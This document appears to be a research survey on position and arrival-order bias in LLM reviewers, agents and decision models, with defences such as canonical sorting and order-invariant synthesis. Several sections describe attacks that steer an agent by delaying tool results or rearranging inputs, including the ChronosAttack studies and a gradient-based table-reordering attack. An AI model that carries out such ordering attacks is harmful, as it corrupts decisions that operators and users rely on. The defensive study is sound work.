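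Eastlake's procedure is one way to make that draw verifiable. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, selects ten committee members at random each year from a pool that had around 100 volunteers when Eastlake wrote. The administrator publishes a numbered list of the volunteers, the exact algorithm, and the future events that will supply its random numbers, such as government lottery draws. After those events, anyone can run the algorithm and check the result.

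The list must not change after publication, because adding or removing one name can change every selection. If a volunteer is found to be ineligible, the administrator leaves the name on the list and skips it if the draw selects it. A review system could treat an invalid submission the same way and keep the order of the rest. Eastlake also advises that the last random source supply much of the randomness, because otherwise someone with a little influence over it could calculate the possible outcomes and push for a favourable one.

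### Fixed order compared with fresh random order

The main alternative to a fixed order is to shuffle the items before every review. Suppose an item succeeds with probability 0.8 if it comes first among four and 0.5 otherwise. Its success rate is then 0.5 + 0.3p, where p is the chance of coming first.

| How the software orders the four items | Chance of first place | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
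| The attacker chooses the order | 100% | 0.80 |
| Unkeyed hash, after trying nine versions | 75% | 0.725 |
| Fresh random order | 25% | 0.575 |
| Fixed order that puts the item first | 100% | 0.80 |
| Fixed order that puts the item elsewhere | 0% | 0.50 |

Random order reduces the attacker's success rate from 0.80 to 0.575 and gives every item the same chance. With a fixed order, the rate depends on where the sort key puts the item. If the key is fair, the average over many items is also 0.575, but whenever the same four items appear together, the same one gets 0.80 and the other three get 0.50.

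If the order is randomized again on each attempt, every retry gives an item another one-in-four chance of coming first. The probability of coming first at least once in five attempts is 1 − (3/4)^5, or 76%. With a persistent key, the same set keeps the same order, so an item in third place is still third after five attempts.

*Ranked by Position* (2026), by Zhang, Cheng and Chen, describes an attacker who sends a recommendation service a list of 25 products, tries up to 50 orders and keeps the one that ranks a chosen product highest. If the service sorted each list by a key the attacker couldn't control, every order would produce the same prompt. The language models in the study rank products by calculated probabilities rather than by writing out an answer, so they should then return the same ranking every time.

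If a reviewer's answers are partly random, repeating an identical prompt can change the verdict. In the illustration, an item that never comes first still has a 50% chance in each attempt. If the attempts are independent and one success is enough, the chance of succeeding within five attempts is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%. Under random order it is 99%, so sorting makes almost no difference to someone with unlimited retries. Besides sorting, the operator has to store the first verdict, return it whenever the same set is resubmitted, and limit how often people can resubmit edited versions.

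### Predictability and audit

A fixed order is easier for an attacker to prepare for. Someone who knows the sorting rule, the template and the other items can build the exact prompt in advance. If they also have access to the same model, they can test different wordings of their item in the position where it will appear. With a random order, they need wording that works in every position, which the JudgeDeceiver injection attack was designed to find.

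The same predictability helps an auditor, who must know the expected order to detect reordering by comparing hashes of the whole prompt. The auditor can sort the stored items by the rule, rebuild the prompt and compare its hash with the one in the log. A mismatch means that the items, the template or the order differed from the stored version. With random order, the operator would also have to record the seed, the number from which the software generated the shuffle.

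Identical prompts also make it possible to replay a review. *VisInject* (2026), a study of attacks on models that process images, comes with a file of 4,475 stored replies from its model judge, indexed by a SHA-256 hash of the input. A reader can reproduce every number in the paper in about 30 seconds without calling the judge. Calling it again should give only about 95% agreement on individual pairs, because the provider offers no way to hold the randomness fixed. If a verdict is disputed, the stored reply is therefore better evidence of what happened than a new run.

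An operator can make the order unpredictable in advance and verifiable afterwards by closing the set first and then taking a random seed from a later public event, as in Eastlake's lottery. However, the review has to wait for the event, and a new seed for each resubmission would again give an attacker extra draws. Using one seed for all versions of a submission prevents the extra draws if the order depends on a fixed identity rather than on the text.

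Some developers already have a reason to sort that is unrelated to security. Draft text for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that servers list their tools in a deterministic order. One benefit is prompt caching, in which a provider saves its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt starts the same way. Adding a tool at the top of an alphabetical list would change everything after it and waste most of the saved work. Numbering tools so that new ones sort after existing ones would preserve that work.

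## Experiments in which an attacker sets the order

The proof that sorting fixes the prompt does not show how much an attacker can gain when inputs are unsorted, or whether sorting keeps an agent's decisions the same. Moafi and Vashagh measured both in *ChronosAttack*, a September 2026 preprint that they expanded into a longer study in December.

### The attacker, the tasks and the trials

The agent in these experiments calls several tools at once and receives the results in the order the calls finish. The attacker can delay results but cannot speed up, alter, add, remove or duplicate them, and has no access to the prompt or the model's weights. Before the trials begin, the attacker picks a target, which is the option they want the agent to choose.

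The six tasks are invented decisions about cloud backup, a shipping partner, a software release, a microgrid, tree planting and water supply. Each has three options and three or four tool reports. In the tree-planting task, the equity report favours the attacker's target, the heat report favours another programme, and the reports on tree survival and cost favour the third. No option is objectively correct, so the results show how far an attacker can move a decision but not how often the attacker can cause a wrong one.

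The study covers six models, but not every model was tested on every task. The preprint reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on the cloud backup and shipping tasks. The later experiments tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini, Qwen3-235B and Claude on the other four tasks, adding 16 combinations of model and task.

In the main test, the model read one report per turn, recorded a provisional decision after each, and then gave a final decision. The researchers instructed it not to treat arrival order as a sign of importance, reliability or relevance. For each model and task, they ran 30 trials in the natural order, set by the tools' ordinary running times, and 30 in the attacker's order. Every trial started in a new chat.

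The experiments tested two kinds of attacker. A fixed attacker chooses one order in advance, knowing only the tools and the options, and uses it against every model. An adaptive attacker tries different orders, observes the agent's decisions and keeps the order that most often leads to the target decision.

### Target rate and mutual information

The target rate is the share of trials in which the agent chooses the target. For an order π tested R times, it is

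ρ(π) = (1/R) × Σ 1[y = c*]

where y is the decision in a trial, c* is the target, and the bracket counts 1 when they match. The steering effect is the change in this rate from the natural order to the attacker's order.

Mutual information measures order sensitivity in general, whichever option benefits. It is

I(Π; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Π)

where Π is an order drawn at random from all the possible ones, Y is the decision, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the decision for someone who doesn't know the order, and H(Y | Π) is the average uncertainty for someone who does. If order has no effect, the two are equal and the mutual information is 0.

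Suppose an agent reads four reports and chooses option A if one particular report comes last, and option B otherwise. That report comes last in 6 of the 24 orders, so H(Y) = −(0.25 × log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 × log₂ 0.75) = 0.81 bits. The order determines the decision, so H(Y | Π) is 0 and the mutual information is 0.81 bits.

Moafi and Vashagh estimated this figure for the tasks with four reports by running all 24 orders ten times each. With so few trials, chance alone produces a value above 0, so they shuffled the orders among the decisions to estimate that amount and subtracted it. In tree planting, the remainder was 0.80 bits for Qwen3, 0.40 for Gemini, 0.32 for Claude and 0.07 for Terra.

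### What one fixed order achieved

The fixed attacker's results ranged from complete success to the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

| Model | Task | Target rate, natural order | Target rate, attacker's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Tree planting and two other tasks | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Software release | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Software release | 57% | 93% |
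| GPT-5.6 Terra | Microgrid | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Tree planting | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Cloud backup | 100% | 7% |

With 30 trials per order, the study can reliably detect only large effects. Among the 16 new comparisons, every difference that passed the study's significance test was at least 37 points, so Terra's 10-point rise in the microgrid task could be due to chance. Gemini's target rate rose by 20 points in the same task, with a 95% interval from −1 to +39.

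In the tasks with four reports, the fixed order moves the report that favours the target from first place to last, on the assumption that the model will favour the last report. This worked on Qwen3 in the tree-planting task. Qwen3 never chose the programme favoured by the equity report when that report came first, but chose it in all 30 trials when the report came last.

Gemini moved the other way in cloud backup, choosing the target less often after the attacker's delays. The other two options gained 93 points between them, so the same delays would have helped an attacker who wanted one of those. In water supply, three of the four models already chose the target in the natural order, so the attacker had almost nothing to gain.

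The attack raised Terra's target rate more with reasoning off than with the low reasoning effort used in the table. With reasoning off, the rate rose from 17% to 100% in the software release and from 33% to 87% in the microgrid task. The gains were larger partly because Terra chose the target less often in the natural order when reasoning was off. The two sets of runs were a month apart, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of reasoning.

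The researchers calculated the order that a set of delays would produce and gave the model the reports in that order, without slowing down any working tools. The model received no timestamps, and two simulated schedules, one lasting a fifth of a second and the other almost eight seconds, produced byte-identical prompts. This isolates the effect of order well, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could cause the delays in a deployed system or whether they would fit within its time limit.

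### Position matters more than the amount of reordering

Moafi and Vashagh also varied how much the order changed, measured by the number of pairs of reports whose relative order was swapped. With four reports, the count runs from 0 to 6. They tested one order for each count, the first in dictionary order, in 15 trials per model. The table lists the orders this rule selects for tree planting. Reports are numbered by their place in the natural order, so the equity report is number 1.

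| Swapped pairs | Order of reports | Qwen3 | Claude | Gemini | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 87% | 40% | 7% |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0% | 67% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 4 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 100% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 100% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

The position of the equity report explains Qwen3's results better than the number of swapped pairs. Qwen3's decision appears to change once four pairs are swapped, but the first four orders all start with the equity report and the last three all end with it. The fixed attacker's order (2, 3, 4, 1) has only three swapped pairs, but it ends with the equity report and also took Qwen3 to 100%. The report's position also fits the 0.80 bits of mutual information, which is close to the 0.81 in the example of an agent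 that follows one report whenever it comes last.

Claude followed no such rule. Its target rate was 67% in the third order and 0% in the fourth, although the only difference between them is that the two middle reports are swapped. An operator therefore can't assume a small change in arrival order is harmless, even if the first and last reports stay in place.

Removing one of the four reports made two models much less sensitive to order. The mutual information fell to 0.02 bits for Gemini and 0.00 for Terra, but was still 0.48 for Qwen3 and 0.20 for Claude. Gemini's highest target rate under any order fell from 100% to 32%. The shorter list may not be the reason for these drops, because removing a report also changes the balance of evidence between the options.

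### Orders found by search

The fixed order did not steer Terra in tree planting, but an order chosen by the adaptive attacker moved Terra from 0% to 60%. A model's resistance to one hostile order is therefore weak evidence that it is safe from others.

When 24 orders are tested in ten trials each, some order is likely to do well by chance, so the researchers tested the best one in 30 new trials. They also chose an order using five of the ten trials and measured its effect in the other five. The target rate rose by 100 percentage points for Qwen3 and 60 for Gemini, so the search's results for those two models were not due to chance alone.

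The full search took 240 trials per model, which an attacker could run only with repeated access to the agent or a copy of it. Moafi and Vashagh do not settle how few observations would be enough. The search also becomes harder as lists grow.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, show that an attacker who has an open model's weights doesn't have to try every order. Their attack rearranges the rows and columns of a table without changing any cell, and keeps the header row on top. A table with eight data rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion arrangements. The attack temporarily represents the order as continuous numbers, uses the model's gradients to adjust them so that the correct answer becomes less likely, and converts the result back into a real arrangement.

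The attack made a wide range of models less accurate, and the harmful layouts also worked on models from other families. The attack aims to cause wrong answers, whereas the ChronosAttack adversary tries to get a particular option chosen. The questions also have correct answers, unlike the six invented tasks. Together, the two studies provide evidence that order alone can steer a decision in one setting and make an answer wrong in another.

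### Four defences against the delay attack

Moafi and Vashagh tested four ways to stop the attacker from choosing the order:

- **Barrier:** the software waits for every result and presents them together in a canonical order, which is deterministic sorting.
- **Random order:** the software shuffles the results afresh for every decision.
- **Order vote:** the model decides separately for each of the 24 orders, and the system returns an option that wins at least 16 votes or abstains.
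- **Order-invariant synthesis:** the model summarises each result in a separate call, without access to the others, and then decides from the summaries in canonical order.

All four methods remove the attacker's choice of order. The researchers held them to a stricter standard, that the target rate should stay near its natural level. Only order-invariant synthesis consistently prevented substantial increases in that rate.

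The barrier's result for Gemini shows why the two standards differ. Gemini chose the target in 37% of trials in the natural order and in 60% with the barrier. The attacker didn't cause that increase, because the barrier produces the same prompt whatever delays the attacker introduces. The order of the reports didn't cause it either, because the canonical order was the natural order.

With the barrier, Gemini received all four reports in one prompt instead of reading one per turn and making a provisional decision each time. Most models changed their provisional decision about once per trial, usually after the second report, and the final decision rarely differed from the last provisional one. Removing the provisional decisions could plausibly change the outcome.

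The evidence for that change is not strong. If 37% and 60% mean 11 of 30 and 18 of 30 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +48 percentage points, so chance could explain the change.

An operator can also sort the reports and keep step-by-step reading by holding them until all have arrived, then passing them to the model one at a time in canonical order. In this experiment, that would have recreated the natural condition exactly. Gemini's 60% may therefore be a side effect of the joint prompt, and it is not evidence that the attack survives sorting.

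Random order can also raise the target rate by itself. If a model chooses the target whenever the equity report comes last and never otherwise, its target rate is 0% in the natural order and 25% under random order. A vote can exaggerate the preference that most orders produce. If 17 of the 24 orders reliably lead to the target, the vote returns it every time, even if the natural order never does.

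Order-invariant synthesis resisted steering better but had side effects. It shifted Gemini's choices by 0.30 without an attack, on a scale where 0 means no change. A summary of one report can omit a detail that matters only in comparison with another, because the model writes the summary before processing the other reports. Singh's experiment with extracted evidence had a similar weakness.

For four reports, synthesis requires five calls, one to summarise each report and one to make the decision. The order vote requires 24 calls, and the barrier requires one. Moafi and Vashagh suggest summarising first and asking for further analysis only if the evidence conflicts or the decision remains uncertain, but they have not tested whether this saves money without weakening the defence.

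The natural target rate is also an imperfect standard. It depends on which tools happen to be fast, and there is no correct option, so a defence that moves Gemini's rate from 37% to 60% hasn't made its decisions measurably worse. The standard is still useful to someone who wants to add a defence to an existing agent without changing its behaviour.

### Sorting an incomplete set

In the ChronosAttack tasks, the agent receives the same evidence whatever the order. A search agent can use early results to decide what to look for next, so when results arrive may also affect which evidence it collects. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this without an attacker. Models from the DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.6 families were given questions that require facts from several documents, such as a comparison of two people's birthplaces.

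The agent received six documents. In the main experiments, the researchers withheld a document it needed, and the agent could make one search. They delivered the documents in eight different orders and ran each order twice. Their main measure is the share of different-order pairs of runs that retrieved different evidence, minus the share of same-order pairs that did. This excess is 0 when changing the order caused no more disagreement than repeating it.

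When agents could search after only two documents had arrived, the excess on comparison questions was 21.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 and 24.4 for GPT-5.6. Sorting the partial set before the model read it still left an excess of 21.7 points. Sorting fixes the order within a pair, but six documents can produce 15 different pairs of early arrivals, and timing still determines which pair the model gets.

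For GPT-5.6, the excess fell to 1.4 points and accuracy rose from 41.0% to 76.4% when the agent waited for all six documents. Most of the disagreement therefore came from which documents the agent had when it searched, not from how the software arranged them. The effects of an early search remained after the rest of the documents had arrived, and through a second search.

Different searches didn't always lead to different answers. For DeepSeek V4, answers after early searches showed only 2.5 points of excess disagreement on the comparison questions, because an agent can reach the same answer from different evidence. The excess was 12.1 points on questions where each step depended on the one before.

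For the release reviewer, the equivalent mistake would be to sort the first two reports to arrive and let the model decide from them what else to investigate. Someone could then influence the investigation by delaying the security report, even though each prompt was sorted.

### Competition for a shared search

Timing can also affect an agent that reads complete evidence. Ren and colleagues split a question into branches, each with its own documents, and let the branches share a single search. Suppose one branch needs a director's birthplace and another an actor's. If the software gives the search to whichever branch requests it first, the branch that finishes first determines which birthplace the agent finds.

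Each branch in the test lacked a necessary document, so both asked for the search in more than 80% of runs. Giving the search to whichever branch finished first added 21.6 points of excess disagreement compared with a fixed priority (95% interval 18.3 to 24.8). The branches' requests were almost equally stable under both rules. Accuracy was also about the same, at 74.1% when the first finisher got the search and 74.5% with fixed priority, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed the added disagreement. When only one document was missing, the branches rarely competed for the search, and the two rules produced almost identical results.

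Their remedy, Confluent Evidence Acquisition (CEA), controls both kinds of timing effect:

1. A plan divides the question into branches and assigns each initial document to one of them.
2. A branch starts work once all its documents have arrived, reads them in canonical order and keeps its notes separate from those of other branches.
3. A priority list, fixed in advance, determines which branch may search. A branch can go ahead once every branch above it has declined.
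4. The search result returns only to the branch that asked for it.
5. The model writes the final answer from the branches' conclusions, also in a fixed order.

With CEA, the excess disagreement in retrieved evidence was −0.2 points for DeepSeek V4 and −0.7 for GPT-5.6. The negative values mean that disagreement was slightly lower between different orders than between repeats.

The method guarantees that each combination of branch decisions, searches and final answer has the same probability under every delivery order. Whatever the order, each branch starts with the same text and reads it in the same sequence, so its chance of making any given request doesn't change. The fixed priority then selects the winner by the same rule, the search returns the same documents, and the final prompt lists the conclusions in the same order.

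The guarantee requires that the plan not depend on delivery, that the search tool always return the same documents for the same query, and that the model's response probabilities depend only on the current request. A live web search could violate the second condition if a page changed between two runs. The guarantee doesn't cover documents that never arrive. Under it, delays can change when each branch starts but not what the branch reads.

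### What waiting costs

CEA saves a little time by letting one branch work while another waits for its documents, whereas a full barrier holds everything back. In tests by Ren and colleagues, final responses from GPT-5.6 took 26.5 seconds on average with CEA and 27.3 with a full barrier, a saving of 3.1%. Accuracy was 88.3% with CEA and 88.1% with the barrier. The first branch finished 8.7 seconds earlier, but the final answer still had to wait for the others. A reviewer that gives one verdict on a complete set of reports would therefore gain little from the more complicated scheme.

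Keeping notes separate saved more tokens than working early did. A version with shared notes made the same number of calls, 9.9 per question, but used 11,505 input tokens instead of 6,877. A simpler version that read all of a branch's documents at once used 2,535 tokens and 3.7 calls. With GPT-5.6, it was about as accurate as taking notes step by step (89.5% against 87.3%). With DeepSeek V4, however, its accuracy on the comparison questions was 67.2%, against 90.5% with step-by-step notes. As with Gemini and the barrier, how a model reads the evidence can matter even when the order is fixed.

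The method also worked when a model wrote the plan from the question alone. On three sets of 100 questions, excess disagreement was between −0.2 and 1.0 points. Accuracy was 12.6 points higher than with early searches on one set and 3.6 points higher on another, and did not improve on the third. However, only 38, 5 and 8 of the plans had two parallel branches. The rest had a single chain, for which CEA waits for all six documents.

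Like the ChronosAttack experiments, this study mostly replayed chosen delivery orders. The timed runs used staged arrival schedules and fixed document collections, so they don't show how CEA would perform with unreliable tools. Nobody tried to steer the agents towards a particular answer. The 21.6 points measure how much timing changed the evidence, and an attacker might not have been able to use that change to produce a chosen outcome.

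### Agents that accept the first offer

In some systems, the agent decides when to stop waiting. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of restaurants and home-improvement contractors. A shopping agent searches a list of businesses, exchanges messages with some of them, receives proposals and pays for one.

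The researchers tested list position and arrival order separately. For list position, they offered the models three identical businesses and varied only their order in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the three positions about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B favoured the third, choosing it in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

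The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, the company's own account of the project, gives these rates:

| Model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

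Bansal and colleagues describe the advantage of the first proposal over later ones as 10-fold to 30-fold. That range is imprecise. All the percentages in the table are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model, so a single purchase can change a ratio greatly. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, choosing the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Still, every model that completed purchases strongly favoured the first proposal.

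The likely reason is that the agents stopped early, without comparing the proposals. Some paid as soon as they had an acceptable offer and never considered later ones. A seller could therefore win by answering quickly or by slowing down its competitors. Microsoft notes that the marketplace's design also affects such results. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

More recent models have a related weakness when they search. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on result pages that included one document supporting a wrong answer and one supporting the right answer. Swapping these two documents on the first page produced a first-position effect of 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of the models. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, nine of the ten showed no detectable effect. The available evidence differed between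 the two conditions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

The results for Claude Opus 5 support early stopping as an explanation. When the wrong document came first, the model adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the trials in which it never opened the right document, and in none of the 58 trials in which it did. The model chose what to open, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that order mattered largely because it affected what the model read.

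A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by holding every offer until a deadline and then showing them all in canonical order, but this would not remove any preference for a position in the list. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured that preference in 28 models, which chose between hotels on 3,600 tasks, each shown in two orders. Five small models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, almost regardless of price or quality. Kireyev concludes that whoever controls the listing order controls that share of these models' bookings.

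The other 23 models responded to the hotels' features, but order still affected at least one of them. The highest rate of booking the first-listed hotel in this group was 80.7%. With two hotels, a model with that rate would on average book a given hotel about 81% of the time when it was listed first and 19% when it was listed second, so anyone who could choose the sort key could change that hotel's chance of being booked by about 61 percentage points.

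## Tests of repeated orders, separate scoring and order-invariant attention

Sorting leaves the model's position bias in place. To address the bias itself, the reviewer can judge the same items in several orders or assess each item separately, or its developers can change the attention calculation so that the items have no order. Some of these methods stop an attacker who controls only the order of the inputs, while others just lower the attacker's chances. A simpler approach is to tell the reviewer to ignore the order.

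### Telling the reviewer to ignore order

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists an instruction to ignore order among its remedies for position bias, but tests of it have had mixed results. When Xu and colleagues told rubric judges to ignore the order of the possible scores, the judges' preference for certain positions fell by only 1% on average. Rewriting the list of scores as ordinary prose increased the preference by 21%. Giving the judge a worked example for each end of the scale reduced it most, by 34%, but it remained statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

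Telling models to avoid position bias can also increase it. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the options were labelled (A) and (B), this instruction increased the models' preference for the second option by over 5 percentage points. It had different effects with other labels.

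In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried a warning on newer models. They also tried having the judge check its own verdict for bias, or having a separate model trained to detect bias check it. The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict in both orders across 500 pairs of answers.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning about position bias | Judge checks itself | Separate model checks |
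|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 60.4% |

The warning helped two judges and slightly hurt the third, and self-checking also helped two of the three. Most of these changes amount to 9 to 22 pairs out of 500, so some may be due to chance. Yin and colleagues call their methods robust, which fits the other six biases they tested better than position bias. Self-checking improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except gpt-oss-120b on position.

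At best, an instruction therefore only weakens an attack. In the ChronosAttack experiments, the agents had such an instruction, and the attacker still steered some of them.

### Judging a pair in both orders

Two answers have only two possible orders, so an operator can run both. The usual rule, also given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, is to accept the verdict if it is the same in both orders and record a tie if it isn't. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) instead picks a winner at random when the verdicts differ.

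Either rule stops a pure ordering attack because the reviewer judges A before B in one call and B before A in another, and the software combines the two verdicts the same way whichever answer arrives first. The rule for breaking ties must also ignore arrival order. If it is random, an attacker gets another chance at a favorable result with each retry.

The number of ties the swap rule produces depends on the model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared verdicts on 1,120 pairs in both orders. The verdict failed to reverse properly in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. The swap rule would therefore leave Llama 3 8B with a usable verdict on fewer than a quarter of the pairs. It would produce hardly any ties for GPT-6 Astra, which flipped on about 1% of pairs in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

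If a reviewer returns probabilities, the operator can average them over the two orders instead of declaring a tie. Suppose answer A's quality gives it an advantage of s over answer B, and coming first gives either answer an advantage of b. The probability of choosing A is then σ(s + b) when A comes first and σ(s − b) when it comes second, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With s = 0.5 and b = 2, these are 0.92 and 0.18. The reviewer favors whichever answer comes first, but A's average is 0.55, so A wins. In this model the average is above one half whenever s is positive, however large b is.

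Real biases may not cancel completely, because a bias can be stronger in one order than in the other. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on which orders to average, warns that averaging evens out a model's preferences without correcting them, and that low disagreement between orders doesn't mean the results are accurate.

### Consensus over seven orders

Longer lists have too many orders to try them all, so operators have to choose a few. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, tested a method called PCFJudge on 300 questions from RewardBench 2, each with four candidate answers. The judge had to find the most factually reliable answer. It read the four answers in seven different orders, and the software combined the results into one score for each answer:

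C = 0.50s + 0.25B + 0.20V + 0.05U

Here s is the average score out of 100, and B is the average of the points given for rank (100 for first place, 67 for second, 33 for third and 0 for last). V is the percentage of orders in which the answer had the top score, and U is the percentage in which the judge marked it as suitably cautious. An answer with an average score of 80 that comes first in five orders and second in two, and is never marked as suitably cautious, gets 40 + 22.6 + 14.3 + 0 = 76.9.

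| Procedure | Calls per question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 86.00% | 86.33% |
| The same order seven times | 7 | 86.00% | 86.67% |
| Three different orders | 3 | 89.33% | 87.00% |
| Seven different orders | 7 | 89.33% | 88.00% |
| Seven different orders, three runs averaged | 21 | 91.33% | 89.67% |

The paper's main results are its highest figures, but they come from 21 calls per question. The fairest test of changing the order compares the two procedures at seven calls. There, different orders added 3.33 percentage points (ten questions) for GPT-5.4 and 1.33 points (four questions) for Claude. Even in the main results, Claude's gain could be due to chance (p = 0.064), while GPT-5.4's probably isn't (p = 0.0025).

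The exact formula made little difference. Huang and colleagues tried seven other sets of weights, including ones that used only the scores or only the ranks, and every version performed better than a single order for both models.

Seven orders help much less than seven independent opinions would. If each order had an independent 86% chance of putting the best answer first, a majority of seven would be wrong less than 1% of the time, but GPT-5.4 was wrong on more than 10% of questions in the single run with seven orders. Most of its remaining mistakes must therefore persist across orders, so reordering will not remove them. Padolsey points out that a panel of different models has the same limitation if its members share a bias.

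On 100 JudgeBench pairs for each model, a two-order version of consensus also scored higher than a single order, by 2.70 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.24 for Claude. This version also had the judge work out its own answer to the question before it could overturn the original verdict, so the gain doesn't come from using two orders alone.

### Why a small set of orders needs a canonical listing

Suppose the software shows the reviewer three reports in the order they arrived and then in reverse. If they arrive as A, B, C, report B is in the middle both times. If an attacker delays A until after B, the order becomes B, A, C, and A is in the middle both times. An attacker who knows that the reviewer neglects the middle report can therefore still choose which report it neglects.

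The appendix to *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, by Liu and colleagues, states that using only some of the possible orders gives an invariant result only if the choice of orders doesn't depend on the order received, so they must be built from a canonical listing. For example, if the software sorts three reports before presenting them forwards and backwards, the reviewer always reads A, B, C and C, B, A, whichever reports an attacker delays. PCFJudge reuses the same seven rearrangements for every question, which weakens an ordering attack if they are applied to answers in arrival order and stops it if the operator sorts the answers first.

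Rotation has the same weakness. It repeatedly moves the first item to the end until every item has been in every position. This balances the positions but hardly changes which items are next to each other. In three of the four rotations of A, B, C, D, report B comes directly after report A. Orders that are not rotations of each other produce different sets of prompts, and there are (n − 1)! such sets for n items. An attacker can therefore choose from 6 sets with four reports and 362,880 with ten.

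Fresh random orders don't need a canonical listing, because arrival order doesn't affect the draw. But an attacker who can retry gets new draws, as with a single random order.

### Ten decision models under reordering

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models and then compared eight remedies on one model. A decision model reads a question and a list of options and gives each option a probability in one pass, without writing any text. Developers use such models to route documents or choose an agent's next tool, often without a person checking the result. Two of the ten models tested were commercial products, JEV and OpenAI's Decisions API, and the other eight were open models with 1.7 billion to 27 billion parameters.

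For a question with n options, the researchers used n orders that together put each option in each position exactly once. They measured average accuracy across the orders and worst-case accuracy, the share of questions the model answered correctly in every order. An attacker who could pick the most harmful of the tested orders for each question would reduce accuracy to the worst-case figure. Testing every possible order could lower that figure slightly.

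On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard knowledge questions with up to ten options, the models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy in the worst case. JEV's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 69.8%, and the OpenAI model's from 56.2% to 35.1%. Larger models tended to be steadier, but even Mammoth, the largest open model at 27 billion parameters, lost 10.4 percentage points.

Accuracy losses grew with the number of options. On a test that matches requests to categories, the OpenAI model kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2% with all 151. On a similar test, the open model Intern-Decision kept 96.8% with four options and 7.5% with 60.

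Part of this growth comes from the measure. Longer lists were tested in more orders, and the model had to be right in every order to count as correct. A model with an independent 1% chance of error in each order would answer 96% of questions correctly in all of 4 orders, but only 22% in all of 151. The flip rate for two orders doesn't have this problem. For the OpenAI model with 151 options, it was 13.5%, which is still substantial but far smaller than the worst-case figure suggests.

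Small effects also add up when a model makes a series of choices. On web tasks with at least five steps, Mammoth kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. By the tenth step, nine of the ten models were more likely than not to follow a different path when the order of the options changed.

### Eight remedies on one model

To compare remedies fairly, the researchers trained a decision model from Qwen3-1.7B and applied each remedy to that model or to a version trained on the same data. The table gives averages over seven test sets. The drop is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, in percentage points.

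| Remedy | Average accuracy | Drop | Passes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 | 1 |
| Divide out the average position preference | 67.9% | 12.5 | Slightly more than 1 |
| Adjust confidence separately for each position | 68.0% | 10.4 | 1 |
| Train twice on the data, reshuffled each time | 68.6% | 9.8 | 1 |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8 |
| Make a shortlist, then rotate it | 68.5% | 0.0 | About 5 to 98 |
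| Encode each option separately | 60.5% | 0.0 | 1 per option, plus 1 |
| Tree attention | 67.9% | 0.0 | 1 |

The eighth remedy, rotating the full list, required too many passes to test on the longest lists. On MMLU-Pro, it reduced the drop from 17.1 points to 8.7, while eight random orders reduced it to 7.8 with fewer passes. Rotation keeps most options next to the same neighbours, which may explain why it did worse.

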